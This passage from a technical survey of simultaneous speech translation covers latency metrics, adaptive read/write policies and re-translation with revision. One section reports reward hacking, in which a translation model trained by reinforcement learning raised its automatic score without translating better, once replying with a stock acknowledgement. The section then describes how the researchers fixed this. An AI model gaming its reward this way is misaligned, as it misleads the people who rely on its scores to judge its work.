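All these formulas compare positions without accounting for which word translates which. *Better Late Than Never* (Polák, Papi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct measure, *true latency*, which links each output word to its source word and averages the time from the end of the source word to the appearance of its translation. In the sentence about Bush and Putin, average lagging gives the wait-2 system a lag of two words, but relative to their source words, "met" appears three words early and "moscow" three words late.

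### Sentences that someone else has cut

Most of the papers Papi and colleagues surveyed test on *bounded* speech, recordings that people have already cut into sentences. Real speech is *unbounded*, with no marks to show where a sentence ends.

Cutting the input into segments beforehand changes the measured lag as well as the quality. When a segment ends, the test software makes the system output the rest of its translation with no further delay. Polák and colleagues call the words released this way *tail words*. In the wait-3 example, they are the last three of the ten words. In one of their illustrations, the end of a German translation appears all at once because the software has signaled that the sentence is over. A live system would need about another half second to detect that.

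AL and LAAL include the first tail word (a word written after the audio ends), and DAL includes all of them. Polák and colleagues propose a measure called YAAL, for "Yet Another Average Lagging", which stops at the last word written before the audio ends. They also found that some systems produce most of their translation after the input has finished, so any figure for their lag is close to meaningless. On one English-to-German test set, they removed 22 of 68 systems for this reason. The systems came from the shared tasks of IWSLT, a yearly speech translation conference where teams compete on the same recordings. In the 2023 contest, the same entries ranked in substantially different orders under the five official lag measures.

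Continuous recordings avoid the artificial ending, but the system's output isn't divided into sentences as the reference translation is. Evaluators usually run the system on the whole recording, split its output to match the reference sentences, and score each piece. A bad split puts words in the wrong sentence and distorts their delays, so Polák and colleagues built a new splitting tool and a long-recording version of their measure. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) extends the approach from text to spoken output.

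The difference matters a great deal for a voice assistant, because a test on pre-cut audio reveals where the speaker stops. On the restaurant call, the assistant most needs to know whether "at seven" was the end.

### What an average hides

A mean lag of 2.4 seconds could describe a system that is always about 2.4 seconds behind, or one that is usually quicker and now and then stalls. Iranzo-Sánchez, Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Going Beyond Your Expectations in Latency Metrics for Simultaneous Speech Translation*, went back to the logs of the 2022 and 2024 IWSLT contests to see which it was. They computed LAAL for every segment and looked at the whole spread. These are the three English-to-Japanese entries from 2024, over 1,570 segments that average about six seconds, with lags in seconds:

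| | BLEU | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 14.6 |
| Team 2 | 19.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 7.5 | 31.3 |
| Team 3 | 17.9 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 10.4 |

The mean lags of Teams 2 and 3 differ by a tenth of a second. On the slowest 1% of segments, about 16 of them, Team 2 is at least 7.5 seconds behind and Team 3 at least 4.8. Team 2's longest lag is three times Team 3's. These figures leave out computing time, so no lag can be longer than its segment, and the 31.3-second lag must come from a segment at least that long.

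Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues tested whether the lags followed a normal distribution, which a mean summarizes fairly, and rejected this for every system and every measure. They also counted how often a system waits for the end of a segment, which they call *over-wait*. AISP_SJTU's English-to-Chinese entry in the 2022 contest's high-lag category did so on 32.6% of segments longer than five seconds, compared with 6.2% for its low-lag version.

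That team had the best BLEU score in all three lag categories. In the high-lag category, it scored 32.0 against 27.6 for the runner-up, with a mean lag only a few tenths of a second longer. Some of its lead may come from translating a third of the longer segments as an ordinary full-sentence system would, and the mean lag hardly reflects this.

Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues would choose Team 3 over Team 2 despite its lower BLEU score, because latency spikes accumulate and the translation falls further behind the speaker. That is a reasonable choice for a live broadcast. But a long lag is sometimes the right decision, for example when a German verb is still missing. Percentiles do not distinguish a system that waits for a good reason from one that is stuck, so somebody has to look at the slow segments.

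### A faster start and later words

Google's newest live translator shows how far two honest measures of delay can diverge. Li and Crew (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, announced the model on December 2, 2026, with the promise of faster audio. Google compared it with its predecessor on 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs, and GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) reports the results:

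| | Time to first sound | Average lag on aligned words | Quality score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | 3.20 s | 4.00 s | 0.54 |
| Gemini 4 Live Translate | 1.83 s | 4.81 s | 0.64 |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) defines both delays. *Initial latency* is the time from the start of the input speech to the start of the output speech. *Word-level latency* is the average time from the end of a source word to the start of its translation, so it is similar to true latency, but for speech. The quality score is based on an automatic count of translation errors, so 0.64 does not mean that 64% of the words were right.

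The new model starts 43% sooner, and its average word arrives 20% later. Suppose it is interpreting for a caller who says "Book a table for Saturday at seven", at 0.3 seconds a word. "Saturday" ends 1.5 seconds in. If that word has exactly the average lag, the restaurant hears this:

| | Translation begins | "Saturday" begins |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | 3.20 s | 5.50 s |
| Gemini 4 Live Translate | 1.83 s | 6.31 s |

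The person at the restaurant notices a quicker interpreter and learns the day 0.8 seconds later.

This could happen in at least two ways. The system could open with words that are safe whatever comes next in the input, then wait longer before the words that carry the content. Or it could use longer phrasing or speak more slowly, so that words it has already worked out have to wait for earlier ones to finish. The averages fit either explanation, and they don't show why quality improved. Translation usually improves with more lag, as in the wait-k results, so some of the gain from 0.54 to 0.64 may come from the extra 0.81 seconds and some from a better model. Running both models at the same lag would separate the two effects.

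Time to first sound measures the delay of only the first word, which is often the least informative one in the sentence. A voice assistant that opens with a stock phrase can bring the figure close to zero without giving the answer any sooner. Word-level lag is a much better measure, but it is an average that counts "the" as much as "Saturday", and the spread in the IWSLT entries suggests that some words lag by far more than 4.81 seconds. Google's method already produces a time for every aligned word, so a tester could report the lag separately for days, amounts, names and the word "not", with the 90th and 99th percentiles beside the mean.

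## Deciding from the content when to write

A wait-k system stays the same distance behind the input whether it is translating an easy phrase or a German clause whose verb is still missing. An *adaptive* policy varies the distance, waiting where the coming words could change the translation and writing where they probably won't. Because those words haven't arrived, the system has to decide from an indirect signal, such as the model's confidence in its next word or the part of the audio on which that word depends.

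### Testing a word against a little more input

Cho and Esipova (2016), in *Can neural machine translation do simultaneous translation?*, took models trained only on full sentences and gave them a rule for when to wait for more input.

1. Read the first few source words (two to seven in their tests).
2. Find the most probable next output word.
3. Read one to three more source words and calculate the probabilities again.
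4. If the extra words matter, add them to the context and return to step 2. Otherwise write the word, and use the same extra words to test the next one.
5. When the source ends, write the rest without testing.

They compared two ways of deciding whether the extra words matter. *Wait-If-Worse* waits if the extra words make the chosen word less probable. *Wait-If-Diff* waits only if they make some other word the most probable. Suppose a system translating "ich bin mit dem Zug nach Ulm gefahren" has written "I", and its best next word is "am". With invented probabilities, the rules work like this:

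| Probability of "am", before and after the extra words | Best word afterwards | Wait-If-Worse | Wait-If-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, then 0.65 | am | writes | writes |
| 0.50, then 0.40 | am | waits | writes |
| 0.50, then 0.15 | traveled | waits | waits |

Cho and Esipova tested both rules between English and each of Czech, German and Russian. Wait-If-Worse tended to give better translations but with a substantially longer delay. Wait-If-Diff sometimes repeated itself, writing the words for "does not mean" three times in one Russian sentence. In another, it wrote the Russian for "normal" and "infrared" in the plural before it had read the noun. The noun was "photography", which is singular, and the model wrote "photos", which agrees with the plural adjectives.

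A third rule used entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible words. It waited if more input would make the model more certain. It did not work as well, although it sounds like the most principled of the three.

All these rules use only a few words of lookahead. If "am" still seems the best word after "mit dem Zug", the system writes it, even though "gefahren" will later make it wrong.

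### Learning where to stop reading

Gu and colleagues replaced the hand-written rule with a separate network trained to choose READ or WRITE, and left the translation model unchanged. They trained the network by *reinforcement learning*, in which a network tries choices and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. The reward was a weighted sum of a score for translation quality and a penalty for delay, with the weights setting the balance. Hirschkind, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *REINA* that this kind of training is hard to stabilize and may never settle on a good policy.

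*Monotonic Infinite Lookback Attention*, or MILk, builds the decision of when to write into the translation model. *Attention* is the mechanism that weights each part of the input when a model chooses its next word. In MILk, one attention component moves through the source from left to right and calculates the probability of stopping at each word. When it stops, the system writes an output word, using all the source up to that point. For the next output word, the component starts from the same source word and never moves back. Because stopping is based on probabilities, training can adjust the stopping points together with the translation, under a penalty for lag.

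MILk's developers reported better results than wait-k at many lags, but they measured lag by average lagging, which Cherry and Foster suspect favors flexible schedules. Hirschkind and colleagues tried attention of this family and found that it took a great deal of computation to train, was numerically unstable and converged slowly.

### Holding back words that depend on the newest sound

AlignAtt needs no extra training because it uses attention weights that an ordinary speech translation model already calculates. Each time a piece of audio arrives, the model drafts a translation of everything it has received. For each drafted word, AlignAtt finds the moment of audio with the highest attention weight. If that moment falls within the last few frames, AlignAtt discards the word and everything after it until more audio arrives. For example, if the audio so far ends in "Fri", the speaker could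 be saying "Friday" or "fries", so a translation of that word could be wrong.

The Charles University team behind *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation* applied AlignAtt to Canary, a model with one billion parameters. The IWSLT organizers' baseline was a cascade of two larger models. These are the development-set results, with lag in seconds and without computing time:

| | AlignAtt: BLEU | COMET | Lag | Baseline: BLEU | COMET | Lag |
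|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, short lag | 20.7 | 0.774 | 1.7 | 22.6 | 0.765 | 1.7 |
| English to German, long lag | 31.7 | 0.878 | 3.8 | 27.7 | 0.843 | 3.4 |
| English to Italian, short lag | 34.8 | 0.762 | 2.0 | 31.5 | 0.696 | 1.7 |
| English to Italian, long lag | 43.6 | 0.823 | 3.3 | 37.8 | 0.788 | 3.2 |

AlignAtt comes out ahead except on BLEU at the short German lag, but the two systems differ in their models as well as their policies. For a cleaner test, Tăsădan, Tomanová and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Based Adaptive Policies for Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation*, ran several policies on one small model. Their own policy adds up the attention that the next word gives to the newest 320 milliseconds of audio. With the threshold at 0.2, a total of 0.55 means wait and 0.15 means write. The best BLEU scores for translation into English, within two ranges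 of average lag, were:

| | 1 to 1.5 s: attention | wait-k | 1.5 to 2 s: attention | wait-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From French | 27.7 | 24.5 | 28.3 | 27.2 |
| From Spanish | 23.3 | 21.7 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| From German | 14.8 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 16.6 |

Wait-k did better than the attention-based method when translating from German at lags of up to three seconds. This is probably because attention to recent sound shows only that the model is relying on something it has just received. It is a weaker sign that a verb is still missing, and missing verbs matter most in German.

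Silence is a more serious weakness. In *Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with a SpeechLLM* (2026), Parcollet, Zhang and colleagues put five seconds of near-silence before each test recording. In English-to-French translation, the COMET score fell from 0.832 to 0.604 with AlignAtt and from 0.820 to 0.509 with wait-k, because both began to invent text. The Charles University system first runs a speech detector and skips stretches without a voice, which should prevent much of this.

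Attention is harder to use with *speech language models*, which are large language models that also take audio as input. They have no separate attention component linking output to source. Audio and text sit in one long sequence, and each token attends to everything before it. *DOA* (Papi and Bentivogli, 2026) recovers the link by averaging only the attention weights from translated tokens to audio tokens over the whole network. It then applies the same rule as AlignAtt. If the system has received 100 audio frames and holds back the last 15, it writes a word aligned with frame 80 and withholds one aligned with frame 90. To keep long recordings manageable, the system drops earlier sentences and the audio that belongs only to them.

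They tested DOA on two existing models without retraining either. Translating English to German at a lag of about 2.2 seconds, Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal scored 0.76 on COMET, close to its 0.78 with the whole recording. The baseline, an AlignAtt-type attention policy on the older SeamlessM4T model, scored 0.70 at about the same lag. SeamlessM4T has one billion parameters and Phi-4 has 5.6 billion, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the policy. The lags also leave out computing time, which would be considerable for the other model tested, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Omni. At its fastest setting, Qwen3-Omni also gave empty output in 9% of cases.

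### Making "wait" a word in the vocabulary

Hikari, the system that stayed silent during the description of the man in the red hat, has no separate policy for deciding when to write. To build it, Koshkin and colleagues added a WAIT token to the vocabulary of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and retrained it to translate. For every 80 milliseconds of audio, the model outputs either a piece of translation or WAIT. The probabilities of WAIT and all the possible pieces of translation add up to one, so WAIT becomes more likely when no piece of translation is likely.

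The model learns the timing from its training examples. Koshkin and colleagues had a language model translate each sentence of their recordings, then used a word aligner to link the translated words to the spoken ones. In the training target, a translated word appears no earlier than the end of the spoken word it translates, plus a random delay of up to 0.2 seconds, and WAIT fills the gaps.

With one token for every 20 milliseconds of audio, about 90% of the target would have been WAIT, and the model learned to produce WAIT far too often. Lengthening the step to 80 milliseconds reduced this. The model also tended to fall behind and stay behind, so the researchers added examples with deliberately delayed translations and scored the model only on how it caught up. This raised BLEU by 6.7 points when translating into Japanese, 8.8 into Russian and 11.1 into German. It also cut the lag by 1.5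 seconds for German and about 0.3 seconds for Japanese and Russian.

On the IWSLT 2025 recordings, English to German, Hikari compared with two commercial services as follows:

| | BLEU | COMET | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | 43.7 | 0.88 | 2.0 s |
| Hikari | 39.1 | 0.80 | 1.6 s |
| GPT-Realtime-Translate | 38.2 | 0.90 | 3.9 s |

The services' lags include network time, which Koshkin and colleagues estimate at less than a second. Hikari is small, with 0.76 billion parameters, and fast for its quality. It trails on COMET, and Koshkin and colleagues think this may be because its output is too literal. Their claim that it has the lowest lag of all systems translating into German is slightly too strong, since a Charles University entry was half a second faster on recordings from Bloomberg.

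This approach depends heavily on the quality of the timing labels. Parcollet and colleagues trained a speech language model with its own wait token and compared two sets of labels. One set came from SimAlign, the word aligner that Hikari also uses. The other matched whole phrases, because a Korean phrase often corresponds to several English words. With the phrase labels, the system ran one to two seconds behind and came close to the quality of full-recording translation. With the word labels, discouraging early output made the translations worse, even though extra waiting should improve them. Parcollet and colleagues think that SimAlign sometimes matches a word to audio that comes before the relevant speech, which teaches the model to write too early. If so, Hikari may also have learned to write too early to some extent.

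### Translation as a dialogue

Many systems translate speech by giving a language model all the audio so far, followed by the translation so far. The model stores intermediate results for everything it has read, but it can reuse a result only if nothing earlier in the sequence has changed. New audio goes in before the translation, so the model has to process the translation again each time, and this work grows as the speech goes on.

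InfiniSST avoids this by treating translation as a chat. Each short piece of speech replaces a user message, and the model replies with the words it can now translate, or with an empty reply if it should wait. New material always goes at the end, so the stored results remain valid. InfiniSST had the best translation quality in the low-latency track of IWSLT 2025.

Ouyang, Ding and colleagues (2026) started with a model that, like Hikari, had learned its timing from word alignments. In *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech*, they tried to correct the faults in those labels with reinforcement learning. They had the model translate each stretch of speech 16 times and rewarded it for quality and speed, as Gu and colleagues had done. If the two rewards were simply added, the model could get a higher speed reward by writing earlier, whether or not the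 translation was right. So they made speed count only for good translations. MetricX, a neural metric, rates each sentence from −25 to 0. A sentence rated below −5 counts as ten seconds late, even if its real lag was half a second. Other sentences keep their real lag.

In one comparison, COMET rose from 0.73 to 0.82 with this training, but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 43.4 and the lag grew from 1.2 to 1.4 seconds. Ouyang and colleagues suspect *reward hacking*, meaning that the model learned to raise its reward score without translating better. Scores from a Gemini model used as a judge supported this suspicion.

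They had already seen a blatant case, in which one model learned to answer the sentence "There is a technique element too" with the Chinese for "Yes, I understand. Thank you." MetricX gave this −0.53, which is nearly perfect. Before scoring, a program has to match each stretch of output to a reference sentence, and the program they first used always found some match. Their final method uses a different program that can report no match, and unmatched output gets the worst possible score. Still, after any policy is trained on an automatic score, a high COMET figure alone is weaker evidence of translation quality than it was before.

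### Learning the timing from a critic

*CRESiST* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not use alignments. It uses two models, an *actor* that proposes when to write each word and a *critic* that scores the proposals.

1. The actor, a smaller network, receives a recording and its finished translation. It samples an order of READs and WRITEs, which changes when each word appears but never which words appear.
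2. The critic is built on Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech language model with seven billion parameters. It goes through speech and translation in the proposed order and tries to predict each translated word. If the actor has placed a word before the speech that supports it, the critic predicts it badly and the score falls. Another part of the score rewards writing several words in a row, which favors early output.
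3. A small part of the critic, the router, learns how probable it is at each point that the system should read on. The actor then trains to copy the router's decisions, and its next proposals are better.

Only the critic's language model and the router run during live translation. After each 400 milliseconds of audio, the system writes words until the router's probability of reading reaches a threshold, normally 0.5.

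Le and colleagues tested the system on long recordings that nobody had cut into sentences. StreamAtt in this table is the version of AlignAtt for long recordings. Each cell gives COMET out of 100, then lag:

| | TED talks, to Chinese | TED talks, to German | Research talks, to Chinese | Research talks, to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRESiST | 73.7, 1.14 s | 86.0, 0.76 s | 79.5, 1.49 s | 85.6, 1.08 s |
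| InfiniSST | 70.7, 1.88 s | 78.7, 1.46 s | 68.6, 1.80 s | 63.5, 1.46 s |
| StreamAtt | 70.2, 2.05 s | 74.4, 2.42 s | 76.6, 2.15 s | 70.6, 1.89 s |

CRESiST is better and faster in every column. This table's InfiniSST had not received the reward training of Ouyang and colleagues, so CRESiST's lead over the improved version is probably smaller. Le and colleagues add that similar reward training also improves CRESiST but can't bring a conventionally trained model to the same level.

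The actor and critic need to learn together. When Le and colleagues trained the language model directly on the first actor's timings, it gave the worst results of the variants they compared and worked poorly in 400-millisecond steps. CRESiST's main practical weakness is that adjusting its threshold barely changes the lag on long recordings, so an operator who wants a slower and safer translation can't easily get one.

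### Whether a confident word stays right

Most of these policies rely on some measure of confidence. In Hikari it is the probability left for WAIT, and in CRESiST it is the critic's ability to predict a word. Confidence is informative, since Hoang and colleagues used it to guide a rule that beat wait-k, and Zhong and colleagues found that it was lower for invented words.

However, a model trained on complete recordings has never had to judge a fragment, and its probabilities there may mean little. The REINA method of Hirschkind and colleagues gives some evidence on this. It tells a system to wait only if more audio would make the right word more probable:

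gain = log p(next word | whole recording) − log p(next word | audio so far)

If the right word has a probability of 0.8 given the whole recording but only 0.2 now, the gain is about 1.4, and the system should wait. If the probability is already 0.7, the gain is only 0.13, and waiting helps little. The whole recording is available only in training, so a small network learns to estimate the gain from the audio so far. At short lags, REINA beat DiG-SST, the closest earlier method. From English to French, it scored 33.1 BLEU at a lag of 0.77 seconds, compared with 30.5 at 1.11 seconds for DiG-SST. For translation into German at a lag of about 3.6 seconds, DiG-SST scored a point higher.

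Before training that small network, Hirschkind and colleagues trained the translation model on recordings cut off at random points. To measure the effect, they divided each system's BLEU across a range of lags by its score on full recordings. Without this training, the ratio dropped from 0.93 to 0.84 for translation into German, from 0.94 to 0.84 into French and from 0.97 to 0.90 into Spanish. They attribute the drop to poor probability estimates on partial audio, so confidence from a model without this training is less reliable.

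With better estimates, confidence would be *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the words given a probability of 90% would turn out right. A designer could test this directly in a simultaneous system by grouping its words by their probability when written, then counting how many in each group the same model would still choose after reading the whole sentence. The test would take little compute, and it would show how often the words that pass a given threshold match the model's choice with the full sentence.

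Even a perfectly calibrated model can get surprising endings wrong. If 95% of sentences that open like the one about the missing Saudi reporter go on to express concern, the model gives "concerned" a probability of 0.95, writes it, and is wrong the other 5% of the time. These errors fall on the unexpected sentences, which are often the ones listeners most need translated correctly.

Confidence also doesn't help when speakers change their minds. The caller in the restaurant example did say "Friday", so a translator should be almost certain of that word. Confidence is therefore decent evidence that the system has understood the prefix, weaker evidence about the rest of the sentence, and almost no evidence about whether the speaker will stand by what they have said.

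### Cutting, dropping and summarizing

Human interpreters choose when to speak, but they also shorten and simplify what they say. *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* (Zhang, Yang and Nakamura, 2026) gives a language model four actions of this kind, in addition to READ and WRITE. IWSLT (2026) named it the best student paper.

| Move | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence cut | Splits a long sentence into short complete ones | Ends a clause early and starts afresh with a connecting word |
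| Drop | Leaves out fillers, repetitions and self-corrections | "These are the morphology level, these are the morphology level embeddings" loses its false start |
| Partial summarization | Merges phrases that say much the same | Two mentions of "the number of spans" become one |
| Pronominalization | Replaces a repeated noun with a pronoun | "Lexical borrowing" becomes "it" the second time |

Cutting a sentence directly addresses the word-order problem, because a translator that ends the sentence before a long description no longer has to hold a verb until the description is over. Interpreters use a related method called the *salami technique*, slicing a sentence into the smallest pieces that make sense on their own.

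The model learns about the moves mostly through its instructions. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o translate a set of talks using each move, then measured the average quality and lag for each. They put those averages into the prompt of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which chose a move at each step. From English into Chinese, German and Japanese, this gave a better balance of quality and lag than the same model fine-tuned to wait or given a few examples to copy.

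The first version of the work, by Zhang and Nakamura (2025), shows the size of the effect. They fine-tuned the same model on three kinds of reference translation and scored it on development data:

| Reference translations | BLEU | COMET-KIWI | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.7 | 0.800 | 0.91 s |
| Salami technique | 57.7 | 0.795 | 0.81 s |
| All four moves | 58.5 | 0.805 | 0.70 s |

COMET-KIWI is a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation. The moves saved 0.2 seconds with no loss of quality, a useful but modest gain. With other ways of adapting the model, the saving was only 0.05 to 0.07 seconds. The system worked from written transcripts, and Zhang and Nakamura calculated the lags afterwards by aligning the words with the recordings, rather than measuring them live.

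Drop is the move most relevant to the restaurant call because it covers self-corrections. With it, the system could translate "Book a table for Friday at seven, no, Saturday" as a request for Saturday at seven. To do this, it has to hold "Friday" back until it hears "no", which ends 0.9 seconds later. A translator with a shorter delay will already have written the wrong day.

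## Showing a draft and revising it

Most of the policies above check each word before writing it, because a translation system cannot take back a word it has spoken. If the system shows text on a screen, it can write a draft first and correct it afterwards.

The simplest way to show a draft and revise it is *re-translation*. Each time a source word arrives, the system translates the whole source prefix from scratch and replaces the old draft. This needs no special model and no rule for when to write. The first words appear quickly, because every draft covers everything heard so far. The last draft can be as good as an ordinary translation, because the model has the complete sentence and doesn't have to keep any earlier wording. But the text changes while people are reading it, an effect known as *flicker*.

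### Counting erased words

The usual measure of flicker is *erasure*, the number of words already on the screen that a revision deletes. Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues (2019), in *Re-translation Strategies for Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation*, gave the measure its name. Write o(i) for the i-th draft, |o(i)| for its length in words, and LCP for the longest common prefix of two drafts, meaning the opening words they share. Then

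erasure at draft i = |o(i − 1)| − |LCP(o(i − 1), o(i))|

normalized erasure = total erasure over all drafts / number of words in the final draft

Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues (2020), in *Re-translation versus Streaming for Simultaneous Translation*, work through a German sentence about new drugs that could slow cancer, in which the verb "verlangsamen" ("slow") comes last:

| Step | Newest German word | Words erased | Draft now on the screen |
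|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neue (new) | – | New |
| 2 | Arzneimittel (medicines) | 0 | New Medicines |
| 3 | könnten (could) | 0 | New Medicines |
| 4 | Lungen- (lung) | 1 | New drugs may be lung |
| 5 | und (and) | 3 | New drugs could be lung and |
| 6 | Eierstockkrebs (ovarian cancer) | 4 | New drugs may be lung and ovarian cancer |
| 7 | verlangsamen (slow) | 5 | New drugs may slow lung and ovarian cancer |

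The system erases 13 words to produce a final sentence of eight, so the normalized erasure is 13 / 8 = 1.625.

This is a harsh way to count. In the last row, only "be" changes, to "slow", but the count is five because the measure also treats "lung and ovarian cancer" as deleted and retyped. Over the whole sentence, the system replaces a word in place only four times. The harsh count makes sense if a reader who has already passed the changed word has to go back and reread from there.

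To measure lag when text can change, the 2020 paper counts a word from the moment it and everything before it stop changing. The *content delay* of the j-th word is

g(j) = the smallest i for which drafts i, i + 1 and so on to the last all begin with the first j words of the final draft

The fourth place on the screen first shows "be" at step 4 and gets its final word, "slow", at step 7. "Lung" appears in fifth place at step 4 and never changes, but it counts as final only from step 7 because the word before it was wrong until then. The eight content delays are 1, 4, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 7.

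For a system that never revises, content delay is the same as the ordinary g(t), so it fits into the existing formulas. Differentiable average lagging, calculated with content delay, puts this translation 3.8 words behind the speaker. If the delay for each position were measured from when a word first filled it, the lag would be only 2.0 words. The difference comes from assuming that a reader gets nothing from a word that may still change, which Arivazhagan and colleagues call pessimistic.

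### Steadying the draft

Some revisions are necessary, like the change from "be" to "slow". Others, like the switch from "may" to "could" and back, only disturb the reader. The 2019 paper introduced two ways to reduce these unnecessary revisions, and both work with an ordinary translation model.

*Biased search* raises the probability of the word that the previous draft had in the same place. With β between 0 and 1:

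new probability = (1 − β) · model's probability, plus β if the word is the one in the previous draft

In an example with β = 0.2 and invented probabilities, the model gives "could" 0.45 and "may" 0.35 at step 5. The bias changes these to 0.36 and 0.48, so "may" stays on the screen. At step 7, the model has received the verb and gives "slow" 0.70 and "be" 0.05. The bias changes these to 0.56 and 0.24, so "slow" replaces "be". Once a new draft differs from the old one, the bias switches off for the rest of the sentence. At β = 1, the old words can never change.

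The other method withholds the last few words of each draft until the sentence is complete, since the newest words are most likely to depend on speech that hasn't arrived. In the 2020 version, a system that has read i source words shows at most i − k words of its draft. With k = 2, the reader of the German example sees "New" at step 3, "New drugs" at step 4, "New drugs could" at step 5, "New drugs may be" at step 6 and the full sentence at step 7. The system now erases two words instead of 13, and only the final version of "New" arrives later than before.

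The 2019 experiments ran a standard speech recognizer and a standard translation model on English TED talks, translated into German. Lag here is the average time from a spoken word to the moment its translation stops changing:

| | BLEU | Lag | Normalized erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain re-translation | 20.40 | 4.13 s | 2.11 |
| Biased search, β = 0.5 | 20.03 | 3.00 s | 0.72 |
| Last 10 words withheld | 20.40 | 5.98 s | 0.53 |
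| β = 0.5 and last 5 words withheld | 20.17 | 4.11 s | 0.12 |

Biased search reduces lag because words settle sooner, and withholding increases it. Together they remove about 94% of the erasure while barely changing quality or lag. The same two settings, tuned only on German, worked for six other languages. For French, erasure fell from 5.25 to 0.11 and lag from 5.96 to 3.86 seconds. BLEU never dropped by more than a point.

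### The comparison with wait-k and MILk

By 2020, most research went into systems that never revise, and nobody had compared them with re-translation. Arivazhagan and colleagues compared the two approaches on written news, translating from German to English and from English to French. They used the same recurrent network design for re-translation, wait-k and MILk, which learns where to stop reading. They required re-translation to keep its normalized erasure below 0.2, which means erasing fewer than one word for every five in the final text.

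Under that limit, re-translation was clearly better than wait-k in both directions. It was about level with MILk overall, and better at several lags when translating into French. Re-translation has no adaptive policy, so this suggests that being able to correct a few words helps about as much as being able to choose when to write them.

They then set β to 1, which rules out any revision and makes re-translation the same as test-time wait-k, a method that had done badly in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Re-translation still beat wait-k at almost every lag and came very close to MILk.

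The difference is the training data. Half of the time, the researchers cut both sides of a training pair to the same random fraction of their length. In one example, the first third of a German sentence is "Die Führungskräfte der Republikaner rechtfertigen" and the first third of its translation is "Republican leaders justified their". The two fragments don't quite match, since the German for "their" comes one word later, but more careful cutting guided by word alignments had worked no better. Without the shortened pairs, re-translation fell below wait-k again, as Ma and colleagues had found.

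A single re-translation model did this at every lag, while a separate wait-k model was trained for each k. Arivazhagan and colleagues suspect that cutting sentences at random makes a model robust to how much of the sentence it has. That fits the later practice of choosing k at random during wait-k training.

Re-translation can also use any better model as soon as one exists. A stronger network added more than two BLEU points at some lags, though for translation from German the gain was noticeably smaller when revisions were forbidden. The drawback is that the system translates a sentence again each time a word arrives. In 2020 this seemed minor, because one translation took about 100 milliseconds, less time than a speaker needs to say the next word.

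### Revising only the last few words

Plain re-translation can rewrite a sentence from its second word onwards. A more cautious approach limits revision to the end of the text. *Opportunistic Decoding with Timely Correction for Simultaneous Translation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2020) adds this to an existing policy such as wait-k. At each step, the system writes the word that the policy calls for, which is final, and a few extra words that it can still change. At the next step, it redrafts the extra words using one more source word and replaces any that have changed.

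In their example, the policy writes "his" after eight Chinese words, and the system adds "welcome to" as a guess. The ninth word means "agreement", so the system replaces "welcome" with "agreement", keeps "to" and adds "President". The reader sees one wrong word for one step, but sees "to" earlier than with wait-k.

If the system takes the most probable word each time, the final text is the same as with ordinary wait-k but arrives sooner. The quality gain comes from beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and picks the best overall. Beam search helps only if the system writes more than one word at a time. In Chinese-to-English translation, the method raised BLEU by up to 3.1 points and cut the lag of a wait-7 system by 2.4 words. The system revised less than 8% of its words when it wrote up to five extra words.

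This 8% is not comparable with an erasure of 0.2, because Zheng and colleagues count only the places where a word changed and divide by the total number of words in all the drafts. For the German sentence about new drugs, their measure gives 4 changes among 32 words, or 12.5%, while normalized erasure gives 1.625.

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Stability in Simultaneous Speech Translation*, trace much of the flicker to beam search itself. Their system at Microsoft shows the best of seven candidates, and when another candidate overtakes it, the text on the screen jumps. They discard any candidate that would change more than the last few words already shown. These are the results for German speech into English, with lag again running until a word is final:

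| | BLEU | Lag | Normalized erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 26.28 | 1.06 s | 1.49 |
| Last 3 words may change | 26.33 | 0.80 s | 0.11 |
| No word may change | 25.13 | 0.69 s | 0 |
| A single candidate, no beam | 19.55 | 1.32 s | 0 |

Allowing the system to revise only three words gave the same quality as unlimited revision, with less than a tenth of the erasure. Many revisions only swap one correct translation for another. In one Chinese example, the system first shows "West central US has many" and then rewrites the whole sentence to begin with "there are many big mountains", although it could have kept the first opening and still been correct.

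### Committing what has stopped changing

Some output has to be final, for instance when a speech synthesizer reads it aloud. A system that keeps revising its draft can still produce final output by committing only the *stable prefix*, the opening part of the draft that successive revisions have left unchanged.

*Local agreement* is the simplest version. *Turning Whisper into Real-Time Transcription System* (2023) describes *Whisper-Streaming*, which transcribes recent audio again at each update and commits the opening words that two successive transcripts share. Suppose successive transcripts of the restaurant call read "Book a table for fry", "Book a table for Friday at" and "Book a table for Friday at seven". The second update commits "Book a table for" and the third commits "Friday at". The paper credits the rule to work on speech recognition by Liu, Spanakis and Niehues in 2020.

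Two drafts can agree on a word that a later draft changes. In the German example, drafts 2 and 3 both read "New Medicines", so local agreement would commit "Medicines" one step before the model switched to "drugs". A rule requiring three matching drafts would commit only "New", but it would delay output by another update. *WhisperPipe* (2026) varies the number of matching drafts it requires. It commits immediately when successive transcripts match perfectly over a long enough stretch, and otherwise waits for a third compatible transcript.

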